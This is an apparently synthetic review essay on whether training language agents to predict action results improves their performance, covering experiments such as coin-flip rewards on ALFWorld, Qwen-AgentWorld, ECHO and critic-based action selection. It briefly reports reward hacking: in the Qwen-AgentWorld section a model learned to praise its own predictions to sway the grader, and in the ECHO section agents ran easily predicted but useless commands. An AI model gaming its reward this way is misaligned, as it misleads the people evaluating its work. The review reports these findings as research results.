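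*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains from adding next-observation prediction to ordinary task training, so that the model learned both from the reward and from what each action did. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score from 70.0% to 77.9% and its success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 60.6% to 68.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 3 and 4 points. These comparisons show that adding the prediction task helped, but not whether the predictions had to be correct.

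### Wrong answers and coin flips

Prediction training gives a model two things at once: correct information about its environment, and hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, set out to separate them. They ran prediction training on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B and compared four conditions:

- **No training.** The original model.
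- **True observations.** The model earns a reward when its prediction resembles what really happened, as in Yu and colleagues' method.
- **Mismatched observations.** The model earns a reward when its prediction resembles the observation from a different step. The targets are real ALFWorld text, but each one belongs to some other situation. The engineer's equivalent would be to predict what a restart will do and then check the prediction against the result of deleting a file.
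- **Coin flips.** Each prediction earns 1 or 0 at random, whatever it says.

The three trained models saw the same 20,000 recorded steps, with the same instructions and the same amount of training. Only the rewards differed.

Che and colleagues then measured prediction accuracy on 1,200 new steps, using another language model to judge whether each prediction correctly described the effect of the action. To measure performance, they had each agent attempt every test task 64 times and calculated pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts. If *c* of the *n* attempts at a task succeed, the task contributes

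$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A task that the agent solves in 16 of 64 attempts scores 25% on pass@1, 91% on pass@8 and 100% on pass@64. A task that it solves only once scores less than 2% on pass@1 but 100% on pass@64. So pass@1 measures how reliably the agent solves tasks, while pass@64 measures how many it solves at least once.

ALFWorld normally gives the agent a list of the commands allowed at each step. Che and colleagues also tested the same models without the list, so the agents had to write valid commands themselves.

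| Training | Prediction accuracy | pass@1, with list | pass@64, with list | pass@1, no list | pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting but tripled its success rate on a single attempt. With the list, training on true observations raised pass@1 by 25.8 points, compared with 23.1 points for mismatched observations and 18.9 for coin flips. At pass@64, the models trained on true and mismatched observations differed by two tasks out of 274, and the coin-flip model solved nine more tasks than the model trained on true observations.

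When the agent had the list, correct observations did help on a single attempt, by 6.9 points over coin flips and 2.8 points over mismatched observations. The advantage over mismatched observations disappeared by eight attempts. The gap between correct observations and coin flips was widest, at 17 points, on tasks that involve examining something under a lamp. Knowing which furniture usually holds lamps would help there, and a model could learn that from correct observations. The single-attempt advantage matters more than its size suggests, because many real agents get only one try. For example, an agent that restarts a live payment service can't rely on succeeding once in 64 attempts.

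Without the list, the model trained on correct observations solved the fewest tasks of the three, and 65% of its commands failed, compared with 50% for the mismatched model. It had become better at predicting what a command would do, but it evidently hadn't learned from this to write commands that worked.

ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, gave much the same result. Training on true observations raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, while mismatched training lowered it to 10.1%. Given 64 attempts at each of 200 test tasks, the untrained model solved 19 tasks at least once, the model trained on true observations 23, the mismatched model 29 and the coin-flip model 32. But all the agents played poorly. The best pass@1 was 1.7%, for the model trained on true observations, so we can learn little from ScienceWorld about what prediction does for a competent agent.

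Che and colleagues also tried a different training method on ALFWorld, in which a second copy of the model is given the next observation and the first copy learns to imitate its word choices. Giving the second copy a mismatched observation lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 points but pass@1 by only 2.6 points. They report the falls in accuracy across all these comparisons as "15.3–61.6%", which means percentage points.

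In a final experiment, Che and colleagues used coin-flip training on an agent that works from screenshots. They tested it on VisualWebArena, which uses websites modelled on real ones, such as shops and forums. Over 139 training steps, coin flips raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8% (from 70 to 80 of 201 tasks). They report this as a 14.3% gain, relative to the starting score. The uncertainty is large (between 1 and 19 extra tasks), and pass@1 rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. They did not include a condition with true observations, because that would have required another model to describe the screenshots. This experiment shows only that coin-flip training can work in another setting.

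### What the training changed in the agents

If more accurate predictions explain little of the improvement, something else must explain the rest. Che and colleagues think the training made the agents consider more options before acting and get stuck less often. With the list, the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating an earlier cycle, compared with 1.9% to 3.3% for the trained agents. The trained agents also more often compared two actions, or proposed an action and then changed their minds. In the coin-flip model, the share of steps with a change of mind rose from 6.0% to 11.7%.

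The figures for changes of mind are rough. A language model labelled the reasoning, and people who checked 60 of the steps it had labelled as changes of mind agreed with only 40.

Another comparison supports the idea that the change is in how the agents reason. Che and colleagues compared the models' predictions with their actions at 710 moments from ALFWorld games. They measured how probable each model considered the real next observation relative to a false one, and this ratio was typically about 10,000 times larger for the model trained on true observations than for the mismatched model. Yet after reasoning, the trained models chose similar actions to one another, and different ones from the untrained model. When made to choose without reasoning, all the models, including the untrained one, had similar preferences.

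Much of the gain could also come from wasting fewer steps, since the agent has only 30 to finish a chore. With the list, 63% of the untrained agent's commands failed because the game couldn't read them or they were impossible at that moment. After training with GRPO, 14% to 20% failed. Yu and colleagues found something similar on tau2-bench, where the share of invalid tool calls fell from 25% to 9%.

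In training, the models practised describing what a given command would do. They never practised giving commands, but their commands improved anyway. This transfer depended very little on whether the descriptions were right.

### How random rewards can improve a model

If GRPO rewards predictions by coin flip and three of eight win, it makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. Over many groups, these random pushes should roughly cancel out, so it seems odd that a model could learn anything from them.

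Researchers first noticed the effect in mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a test of 500 problems rose by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

They attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. The limit is proportional, so at 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model had a useful habit of working through problems in computer code without running it, and that habit rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

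Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorised answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that clipping gives no useful signal under random rewards, and found that these rewards also improved models in the Llama and QwQ families. They suggest that a strong model makes few mistakes, so random rewards rarely reinforce one. They also found that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which is hard to reconcile with Che and colleagues' finding that coin-flip training lets an agent solve more tasks over 64 attempts.

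*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't account for the gains. It used snapshots of OLMo-2 saved at successive points in the model's original training. Early snapshots gained almost nothing from random rewards. One later snapshot started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight training runs, mainly because four of the runs reached between 59% and 78%. Across the twelve latest snapshots, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

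The instructions also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has if the prompt triggers them.

### How much the coin-flip result settles

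Mao and colleagues' result is a reason for caution in interpreting the coin-flip experiment. The rewards gave Che and colleagues' coin-flip model no information about ALFWorld, but the model still read 20,000 descriptions of household situations, each with an instruction to reason step by step about the effect of an action. It therefore practised reasoning about consequences without accurate feedback. The experiment shows that accurate feedback contributes little to these gains, but it doesn't rule out a larger contribution from the practice. Training a model with coin-flip rewards on unrelated questions, such as arithmetic, would help to separate the two.

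If training on the results of actions helps because agents work through the kinds of situations they will face, practice at forecasting elections won't provide the same gains. If almost any reinforcement learning would help, forecasting practice might well produce a better agent, but so would arithmetic practice. Anyone who trains a forecaster and finds that it acts better would need to rule out this second explanation, for example by training another copy on the same questions with the outcomes shuffled.

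The coin-flip result also seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, whose reward for well-formed output barely helped the same model on the same game. One possible explanation is that GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If 99% of a model's outputs are well formed, 92% of groups of eight will have identical rewards, compared with fewer than 1% when rewards are coin flips. The formatting reward may therefore have led to far fewer real updates over the same amount of training. Neither group tested this explanation. Yu and colleagues also collected their data from the model's own games, while Che and colleagues used a stronger model's.

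Another of Che and colleagues' experiments suggests that these effects are unstable. They scored each group of predictions against the true observations, then shuffled the scores within the group. Like a coin flip, a shuffled score gives no information about which prediction is best. But pass@64 with the list was 71.5% after this training, compared with 87.2% after training on coin flips. Either the number of real updates matters a great deal, or results vary a lot between training runs, as they did for Mao and colleagues. Che and colleagues' error bars come from resampling the test tasks, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the training were repeated. The 2.8-point gap between true and mismatched observations could easily be noise, and so could the coin-flip model's lead in pass@64.

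Shuffling the scores also reduced the mismatched model's performance, from 83.2% to 75.5%. So rewarding predictions consistently helped, even though the target was wrong.

The experiments were also small. The models had 7 billion parameters, two of the three environments were text games, and training lasted about 620 steps at most. A model that starts out failing at most commands has more to gain than a stronger agent from any training that makes it more orderly. True observations raised ALFWorld prediction accuracy by only 11 points, so the experiment doesn't test what a very large improvement would do in an agent that could use it. Che and colleagues also didn't continue with ordinary task training, the stage at which Yu and colleagues got their best results. Accurate predictions might help later, when the agent starts to learn from success and failure.

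The results are compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues that broadly capable agents must contain an accurate model of their environment, because agents that fail one task in six on all 64 attempts are far less capable than the proof assumes.

### Where accurate predictions seem to matter

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that accuracy can matter. The researchers trained small models from scratch to solve 2×2 and 3×3 Rubik's cubes. Ordinary training gave the models each scrambled cube and its shortest solution, but not the positions in between. Some models were also trained to predict the colour of every square after each move. All the models then had reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for solving a cube.

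State practice helped models solve the 3×3 cube. Models without it solved 16.9% of test cubes after reinforcement learning, compared with 27.9% for models that did it beforehand and 29.6% for models that did it alongside ordinary training. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and both gains are far larger than the differences between runs.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the models used what they had learned. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the cube's colours from a model's internal activity. The probe's accuracy shows how well the model keeps track of the cube. They then replaced the model's internal record of the cube with a record of a different cube. Models with state practice more often chose a move that suited the substituted cube, so they were relying on that record to choose moves. Che and colleagues found no such connection on ALFWorld,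 where models with very different expectations chose similar actions.

To test whether a more accurate record leads to larger gains from reinforcement learning, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 models for each size of cube, varying only the amount of state practice. On the 2×2 cube, probe accuracy correlated strongly with the gain from reinforcement learning (0.80). Without state practice, a model solved almost nothing before or after reinforcement learning. With the most practice, reinforcement learning raised the share solved from 12.9% to 37.7%.

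On the 3×3 cube, the correlation was 0.35. It rose to 0.84 when Gupta and colleagues left out the seven models with the least accurate records, arguing that these solved only easy cubes and had more room to improve. But reinforcement learning added only about 4 to 6.4 points in every case, and the model with no state practice gained the most. Almost all the benefit of state practice on this cube came before reinforcement learning. The best model finished at 44.4% and the one without state practice at 18.5%, about the same gap as the 26 points between them at the start.

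Extra training can't be the whole explanation here. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the total amount of data used before reinforcement learning, the models did best with about an eighth of it devoted to state practice and the rest to solutions. No models practised on the wrong colours, so the study lacks the control that undermined the ALFWorld gains. The evidence from the overwritten records partly makes up for that.

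Differences between the cube and the household game probably explain the contrast. Which moves are good on a cube depends on every detail of its colours, and these models began with no knowledge of cubes. In ALFWorld, the next observation is often a list of objects, most of them irrelevant to the chore, and a language model already knows a lot about kitchens. As in the planning experiments, accurate predictions seem to help when they concern the things a choice depends on.

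In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this idea to language agents. Before each action, the agent writes down what it believes about the environment and what it still needs to know. The researchers search the recorded games for relevant steps, and a larger model uses them to write an explanation that corrects the agent's beliefs and supplies the missing information. The agent trains on these explanations instead of on the next observation, and then goes through a little imitation of good play and ordinary reinforcement learning.

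Training on the explanations beat next-observation training in every comparison of overall success. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 74.0% with neither kind of training, 76.8% after predicting observations and 83.1% after learning from the explanations. On WebShop, the figures were 59.4%, 67.2% and 73.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the explanations scored about 3 points higher than next-observation training on each benchmark. The gains on ALFWorld were largest on the harder chores, such as cooling an object or finding two of them. But the explanations came from a model several times larger than the agent, which may have passed on some of its knowledge. It is also unclear from this comparison whether the agent would have gained as much from explanations of some other situation.

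## How far does practice at predicting action results carry over to new kinds of task?

An agent that practises predicting ALFWorld's responses and then does ALFWorld's chores better has carried over a skill within a single game. Event forecasting would have to carry over much further, from elections and share prices to an engineer's servers. Experiments that train an agent's predictions on one kind of task and test it on another give a rough idea of how far such practice carries over. If learning to predict what commands do barely helps with unfamiliar commands, learning to predict elections should help even less, at least where the benefit comes from knowing more about actions. Calibration may be an exception, since OpenForecaster's improved calibration extended to science and general-knowledge questions.

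### Single predictions, then whole tasks

The widest gains are in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models published in June 2026. They started with an internal 35-billion-parameter model that had been pre-trained and then trained to imitate good answers. In each exercise, the model read a record of an agent's work, for example at a command line, up to the agent's latest action. It then reasoned about what would come back and wrote out the response it predicted. Another language model compared this prediction with the real response and graded it on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy. Those grades made up 90% of the reward, and small programs that checked specific facts supplied the rest. During the exercises the model never used a tool or took a second step.

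The developers then ran the model as an agent, with no further training, on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software tasks | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Collects facts from the web into tables | 33.4 | 46.2 |
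| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital work, such as email and scheduling | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | Similar everyday work | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | Calls software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last three benchmarks come from areas that the developers say were absent from the exercises, yet the gains there (11.3, 9.7 and 9.0 points) were larger than on the command-line and software tasks. BFCL may be closer to the training data than that description implies, because one of the seven areas in the data consists of structured tool calls and the replies to them. BFCL scores rose by 15.5 points on web search and 13.1 on conversations with several turns, but by only about 2 points on isolated function calls, where the model already scored 77 to 78. These differences suggest that the exercises helped mainly with keeping a long task on track, although each exercise lasted a single step.

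On WideSearch, practice at predicting what tools and searches would return helped about as much as practice with a real search engine. The model trained only on these predictions scored 46.2. In a separate experiment, the developers trained the same starting model as an agent with live web search, and it reached 45.6 in the first 60 training steps.

The reason for these gains is much less clear. The paper compares the agent only with the same model before the exercises, not with copies that practised on responses from the wrong step, received random rewards or spent as long on unrelated questions. Che and colleagues found that agents trained with mismatched answers or coin flips kept most of the gains on ALFWorld, so the Qwen results can't show how much depended on predicting correctly. The internal model was also unfinished when the exercises began. It reached 64.9 on Claw-Eval and 49.4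 on QwenClawBench after them, about the same as the 65.4 and 47.9 that the public Qwen model of the same size scored in a different experiment in the paper. The exercises brought an unfinished model to roughly the level of the finished one, and other kinds of reinforcement learning might have produced much of the same gain.

The developers also checked whether the agent made better predictions while acting after the exercises. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they compared each expectation the agent had written down with the result. The share that were right rose from 69.9% before to 78.3% afterwards.

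One task shows how this could matter. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages sent to the list. Before the exercises, the agent predicted that a new delivery route would be enough, tried several variations and ran out of time. After the exercises, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before checking delivery routes. It added the list's addresses to the known recipients and passed.

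The developers overstate this result when they take it as direct evidence that the gains come from predicting before acting. Each model chose when to write down an expectation, so the two percentages cover different steps, and a model that does this mostly in easy situations will look more accurate. Prediction and performance improved together, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't establish what caused the gains.

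Another experiment tested whether learning to predict results in one area improves predictions in others. The developers trained a model only on command-line records and graded its predictions in four areas on a scale of 0 to 100. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on the command line, from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 on tool calls. They conclude that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions.

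But the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten training steps, and ten updates from command-line records can't have taught the model much about search engines. More likely, the training brought out knowledge the model already had, or taught it what kind of answer the grader scored highly. The grader could be influenced. In some runs, the model learned to praise itself in its predictions, such as by saying that an operation had completed successfully, and the developers had to redesign the reward to stop this.

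### Predicting while learning to act

Other researchers have added prediction to ordinary agent training instead of running it as a separate stage. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, did this with agents that work at a command line. Ordinary GRPO updates such a model only on the commands it wrote, and it learns little from a task unless some attempts succeed and others fail. In one of their settings, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. The failed ones still contained plenty of information, such as error messages and file contents, so ECHO also trains the model to predict that text. The training reduces the total

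$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}},$$

where the second term is small when the model gives a high probability to what the terminal really printed, and $\lambda$, here 0.05, sets how much this counts.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each model made 445 attempts. A model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 12 times after ordinary GRPO and 23 times after ECHO. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded 23 times after GRPO and 48 times after ECHO. A third model, which had first been trained to imitate about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model, succeeded 34 times after GRPO and 35 times after ECHO. The demonstrations may already have taught it how terminals behave.

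Shrivastava and colleagues then measured prediction on sessions recorded by a different, stronger model. On tasks like those in its training, the 8-billion-parameter model typically gave each piece of the real output a probability of 75% before ECHO and 93% after. Prediction also improved on two sets of less familiar tasks, but by less, from 63% to 73% and from 70% to 78%.

Ordinary GRPO barely changed these probabilities, yet it raised the same model's success rate on new tasks in the training pool from 34.2% to 54.9%. ECHO raised it to 63.7%. An agent can therefore improve a great deal at tasks without getting better at predicting what the terminal will print.

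ECHO's comparison with plain GRPO does not show whether the extra predictions had to be right. Lu and colleagues tested this with their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had gained about 8 points over plain GRPO on both ALFWorld and WebShop. When they shuffled the observations so that they no longer followed from the actions, the gains shrank to 2.2 points on ALFWorld and 0.6 on WebShop. When they replaced the observations with random text, the gains disappeared.

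Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with Che and colleagues' result. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the prediction exercises were the only training, so an agent could improve just by becoming more orderly. Lu and colleagues' agents could learn to be orderly from the task rewards, so the predictions could help them mainly by providing information. The training methods also differed. Lu and colleagues trained the model on the text of the observation itself, so a wrong text taught it something false, whereas a coin flip only rewards one of the model's own guesses at random.

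To see how far the benefit of correct predictions in the practised game carried over, Lu and colleagues trained the model on ALFWorld alone and tested it on unfamiliar ALFWorld households and on WebShop. In the new households, it completed 76.3% of tasks, compared with 66.7% after plain GRPO. On WebShop, it succeeded 10.8% of the time, nearly double the 5.7% after plain GRPO. But the same model reached 68.6% when it trained on WebShop itself, and the untrained model reached 11.3% when instructed to write out its reasoning before each action.

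Prediction practice may also have kept the model from getting worse at other tasks. On WebShop, which gives partial credit for buying something close to what the customer wanted, the untrained model scored 23.1 with simple instructions. It scored 13.2 after plain GRPO on household chores and 44.8 after training on chores with prediction. Rewarding a model only for finishing chores seems to narrow its abilities, and predicting ordinary text may counteract that.

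### From a programming language to a word game

*True Agents Model the World* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports signs of the same protective effect, along with a much less consistent pattern of gains and losses. The researchers used ECHO's method to teach models Forth, an old programming language that few models know well. The agent could submit code, run it and search the documentation, but never saw the tests that decided its reward, so it had to work out whether its program would handle every input. During training, the researchers also tested the model on harder Forth problems, web research, the word game Wordle and a collection of tasks that need many tool calls. The results are early, and Prime Intellect suspects that chance explains some of the differences.

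A model with 4 billion parameters practised on Forth problems of difficulty 0 to 5 and was tested on level 6. When it also practised predicting what its programs would print, it did better on these harder problems than with plain reinforcement learning, although the two methods did equally well on the training problems. Adding predictions also made it much better at Wordle in every comparison with this model. This makes some sense, because a Wordle player has only a few guesses and must think about what each will reveal.

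The effect of prediction practice on general tool use depended on how many steps the agent could take in each Forth exercise. With a limit of 200, agents given prediction practice did worse than agents trained with plain reinforcement learning. With a limit of 10, they did clearly better, but none of the models trained under that limit improved on the harder Forth problems.

The web research results are even harder to interpret, since prediction practice on Forth helped in one set of runs and hurt in another. Prime Intellect attributes this to whether the models got into the habit of searching. In the first set, the models that practised prediction searched the Forth documentation more often, and frequent searching helps in web research. In the second set, they soon stopped looking things up, and their advantage disappeared. An event forecaster that trains with a search tool could pick up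 the same habit.

When the small model had to predict the documentation as well as its programs' output, its performance collapsed after about 600 steps. A much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, began to fail at Forth after about 50 steps, though its scores on the other tests held up. With the prediction term at a tenth of the weight, GLM-4.5-Air mostly stayed ahead of plain reinforcement learning on the Forth test for about 500 steps, then its score dropped suddenly. By then it had seen each training problem almost ten times, so it may have begun to memorise them.

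Prime Intellect also measured how well its models predicted Wikipedia articles, which were unrelated to the training tasks. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed this, but practice at predicting tool outputs clearly improved it, whichever tasks the model had practised on. Predicting tool outputs resembles a language model's original training, and the researchers think it restores some skills that later training suppresses. If so, some of the apparent carry-over is the recovery of old abilities. Event forecasting by reinforcement learning might not share this benefit, because it rewards the model for a probability and never requires it to reproduce text.

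### Looking ahead in form only

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that language models can write fluent predictions of an action's result without being able to predict it, which they call the format-capability gap. Similarly, a new employee could fill in a required "expected result" box before every server change without knowing what the change will do.

One study trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 worked examples of answering questions by searching. Before each action, the examples included a passage imagining the next steps, a few keywords and a percentage chance of success. The model produced this format correctly 99.86% of the time, but it averaged 37.4% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 38.2% for a copy trained without the imagined futures. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% and the copy 46.1%,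 and on competition mathematics they tied at 28.0%. In two other models, the difference was never more than 1.3 points in either direction.

The experiment shows that looking ahead in this way didn't help. The evidence that the predictions were inaccurate is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues infer this from the flat scores and some examples of false predictions, without grading the predictions systematically. The flat scores alone are little evidence of inaccuracy, since prediction accuracy and task success were not closely linked on ALFWorld.

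Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by teaching the model to look ahead earlier and on a much larger scale. They had 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) of recorded agent work. For some steps, a larger model read what happened next and wrote a plan of the likely route to the answer, with a percentage chance of success. They told it not to reveal specific facts that the agent hadn't yet found. They then added these plans to the records, which increased the total by only about 3 billion tokens, and trained the model on the result.

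The model then trained on the worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when its keywords turned up later in the task and when its stated chance of success matched the outcome. The second reward has the same formula that Chandak and colleagues used to train OpenForecaster. The finished model averaged 50.6% on the search benchmarks and 29.5% on mathematics, modest gains over the 46.1% and 28.0% of the model with no look-ahead training, which had learned from the same records without the inserted passages. The larger model may also have passed on some of its own knowledge through the passages. Most of the inserted passages were in research and mathematics records, and the tests covered the same two areas, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of foresight carries over to new kinds of task.

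### What made practice spread

Practice seemed to carry over best when the text to be predicted depended closely on the action. Shrivastava and colleagues trained their best 8-billion-parameter model for 100 more steps without task rewards, so that it learned only by predicting the results of its own commands. Its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points from about 11% on a set of Python programming tasks and by 5.2 points on a mixed set of command-line tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. They suspect the difference comes from the feedback. A faulty Python program produces an error message that points to the mistake, while the third set often involves files, settings and running processes that the screen doesn't show.

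These figures are the best changes during the extra training, so they somewhat overstate the gains. The gains on the first two sets appeared only after the researchers removed records with malformed commands. In very short early tests, Prime Intellect found that training on prediction without task rewards clearly made agents worse, and it recommends never removing the rewards. Shrivastava and colleagues started from a model that could already do some of the work, which may explain why it improved.

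It also helped when the model could work out the answer instead of having to remember it. The output of a Forth program follows from the code. When the 4-billion-parameter model practised predicting only program output, it could repeat the same problems more than 38 times without getting worse on new ones. Predicting a page of search results depends mostly on knowing facts. When the same model trained on web research, its test scores fell sharply after about one pass through the questions, and its Wordle scores fell too.

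Lu and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because WebShop's pages contain unpredictable product codes. If a model gives a piece of text the probability $p$, the standard training formula pushes it to learn that piece with strength $1-p$. A random code with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, more than the 0.80 for a sensible word with a probability of 20%. Lu and colleagues used a strength of $p(1-p)$ instead, which gives 0.01 for the code and 0.16 for the word, and ignored text that the model already predicted fairly well. With the standard formula, their agent scored 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below the 70.0% and 60.6% it scored without prediction practice.

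ECHO uses the standard formula successfully, but at a low weight and on terminal output, which is more regular. At four times that weight, some of Shrivastava and colleagues' agents collapsed into running commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

By these standards, event forecasting is poor practice for an agent. The forecaster's actions don't affect whether a minister resigns, and the answer depends on particular facts about the minister, much as the contents of a search results page depend on particular facts. An agent can more easily reuse general patterns, such as how often ministers survive a scandal, but mainly when dealing with other people.

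An agent also has to use its foresight when it acts. Zhang and colleagues tried their early look-ahead training on a model that then learned to act without writing down what it expected. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 45.2% on the search benchmarks, slightly below the 46.1% of a model without the look-ahead training. When both models wrote out their expectations before each action, the early training gave a small advantage, 49.1% against 47.0%. An event forecaster learns to give a probability when asked, but that training doesn't teach it to predict the result of its own action, such as a restart, before taking it.

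## Do agents choose better when they have better predictions?

An agent can have an accurate prediction and still choose badly, because it also has to ask for the prediction at the right moment, read it correctly and act on it. Researchers have used two methods to test whether better predictions lead to better choices. Some give agents predictions about the agents' own options. Others have agents bet or spend money based on event forecasts, which is closer to what practice at forecasting could offer.

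### An exact simulator that most agents used badly

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator where they could try a move and see the result before choosing what to do in the real task. The simulator was a copy of the task, so its predictions were exactly right. The four tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

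Averaged over the tasks, six of the nine models succeeded less often when they had access to the simulator's perfect predictions. One did equally well, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by 1 and 2 percentage points. Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it in 21% of attempts and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. But using it more did not help. Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in more than 99% of attempts, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues made the agents simulate every action first, the average success rate fell on all four tasks.

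To find out why, they had another language model sort the cases in which the simulator had helped or hurt. The agents often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. Others misread the simulated result. Many also used the simulator to confirm the one idea they already had instead of comparing several.

Part of the damage may come simply from lost turns. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated move uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real move does, so an agent that has to simulate everything first has only about half as many turns for real moves. With a simulator, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, which suggests that stronger models can learn something from one. Models have improved a great deal since then.

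### Building the comparison into the method

Other systems always propose several actions, predict the result of each one and pick the best, instead of letting the agent decide when to look ahead.

In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) use predictions to choose between software tool calls. Trial and error can be expensive with these tools. For example, an assistant can't make ten payments and keep only the correct one. Their method, DyMo, trains a small model both to write tool calls and to predict whether a call will succeed or return an error. For each request, the model writes several possible calls, estimates each one's chance of success and sends only the one most likely to succeed.

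The model got 84.3% of test requests right with one candidate call per request, 86.7% with two, 88.2% with eight and 88.4% with 64. The gains levelled off quickly, as they did for planners that searched more candidates with an imperfect model. Comparing candidates also made the model more consistent. It got 75.6% of requests right on all of eight separate attempts without the comparison, and 86.1% when it chose each attempt from eight candidates.

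The model also used its predictions to decide when to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues told it to refuse unless its best call had at least a 92% predicted chance of success. About 94.5% of the calls it sent were correct. It refused 24% of requests when it considered one candidate call and 13% when it considered 64. These results cover single requests, not long tasks, and the model also rejected many calls that would have worked. It had learned to predict results partly from logs of earlier runs on the same benchmark, so familiarity with the test may explain some of its accuracy.

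*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that more accurate predictions produce better choices. Its agent had 4 billion parameters and had already had some reinforcement learning on ALFWorld's household chores. At each step, the agent proposed four actions. A separate world model predicted what the agent would see after each one, and a third model, the critic, estimated the chance of finishing the chore from there. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate.

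| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Chores completed |
|---|---|
| Took a single proposal | 54.4% |
| Took the most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Used the critic, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Used the critic, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Used the critic, with the true results | 70.4% |

The last three rows differ only in the quality of the predictions, and success rises with it. The test had 274 games, so chance could explain part of each increase, but the order is what one would expect if accuracy matters. The trained world model's predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of the results that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects, since it couldn't know what was in a closed cupboard.

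The critic also mattered. It usually rated two actions about the same, and it ranked only 57% of pairs correctly. It was much more accurate when the choice of action strongly affected the outcome. In 12 pairs, one action had led to success in all three trial runs and the other in none, and the critic picked the right action in 11 of them.

Gao and colleagues then trained the agent to prefer the actions that the world model and critic had favoured. Its success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, even though it now acted without either of them. When it trained for the same length of time to prefer its own most common proposals, its success rate barely changed, at 56.9%. In the earlier ALFWorld experiment, by contrast, coin flips produced most of the gain. The results may differ because Gao's agent had already learned to avoid invalid commands.

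The full method repeats this cycle throughout training, using real results to check how far to trust the critic and retraining the world model on what the agent does. With a similar number of real steps, it reached 87.5% success on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for a standard training method. Several other improved methods came close to that without predicting anything, so the ALFWorld result is only weak evidence for the value of prediction. The method's lead over these other methods was wider on ScienceWorld, a game about school science, where it reached 52.9%, compared with 46.5% for the best of them and 39.3% for the standard method.

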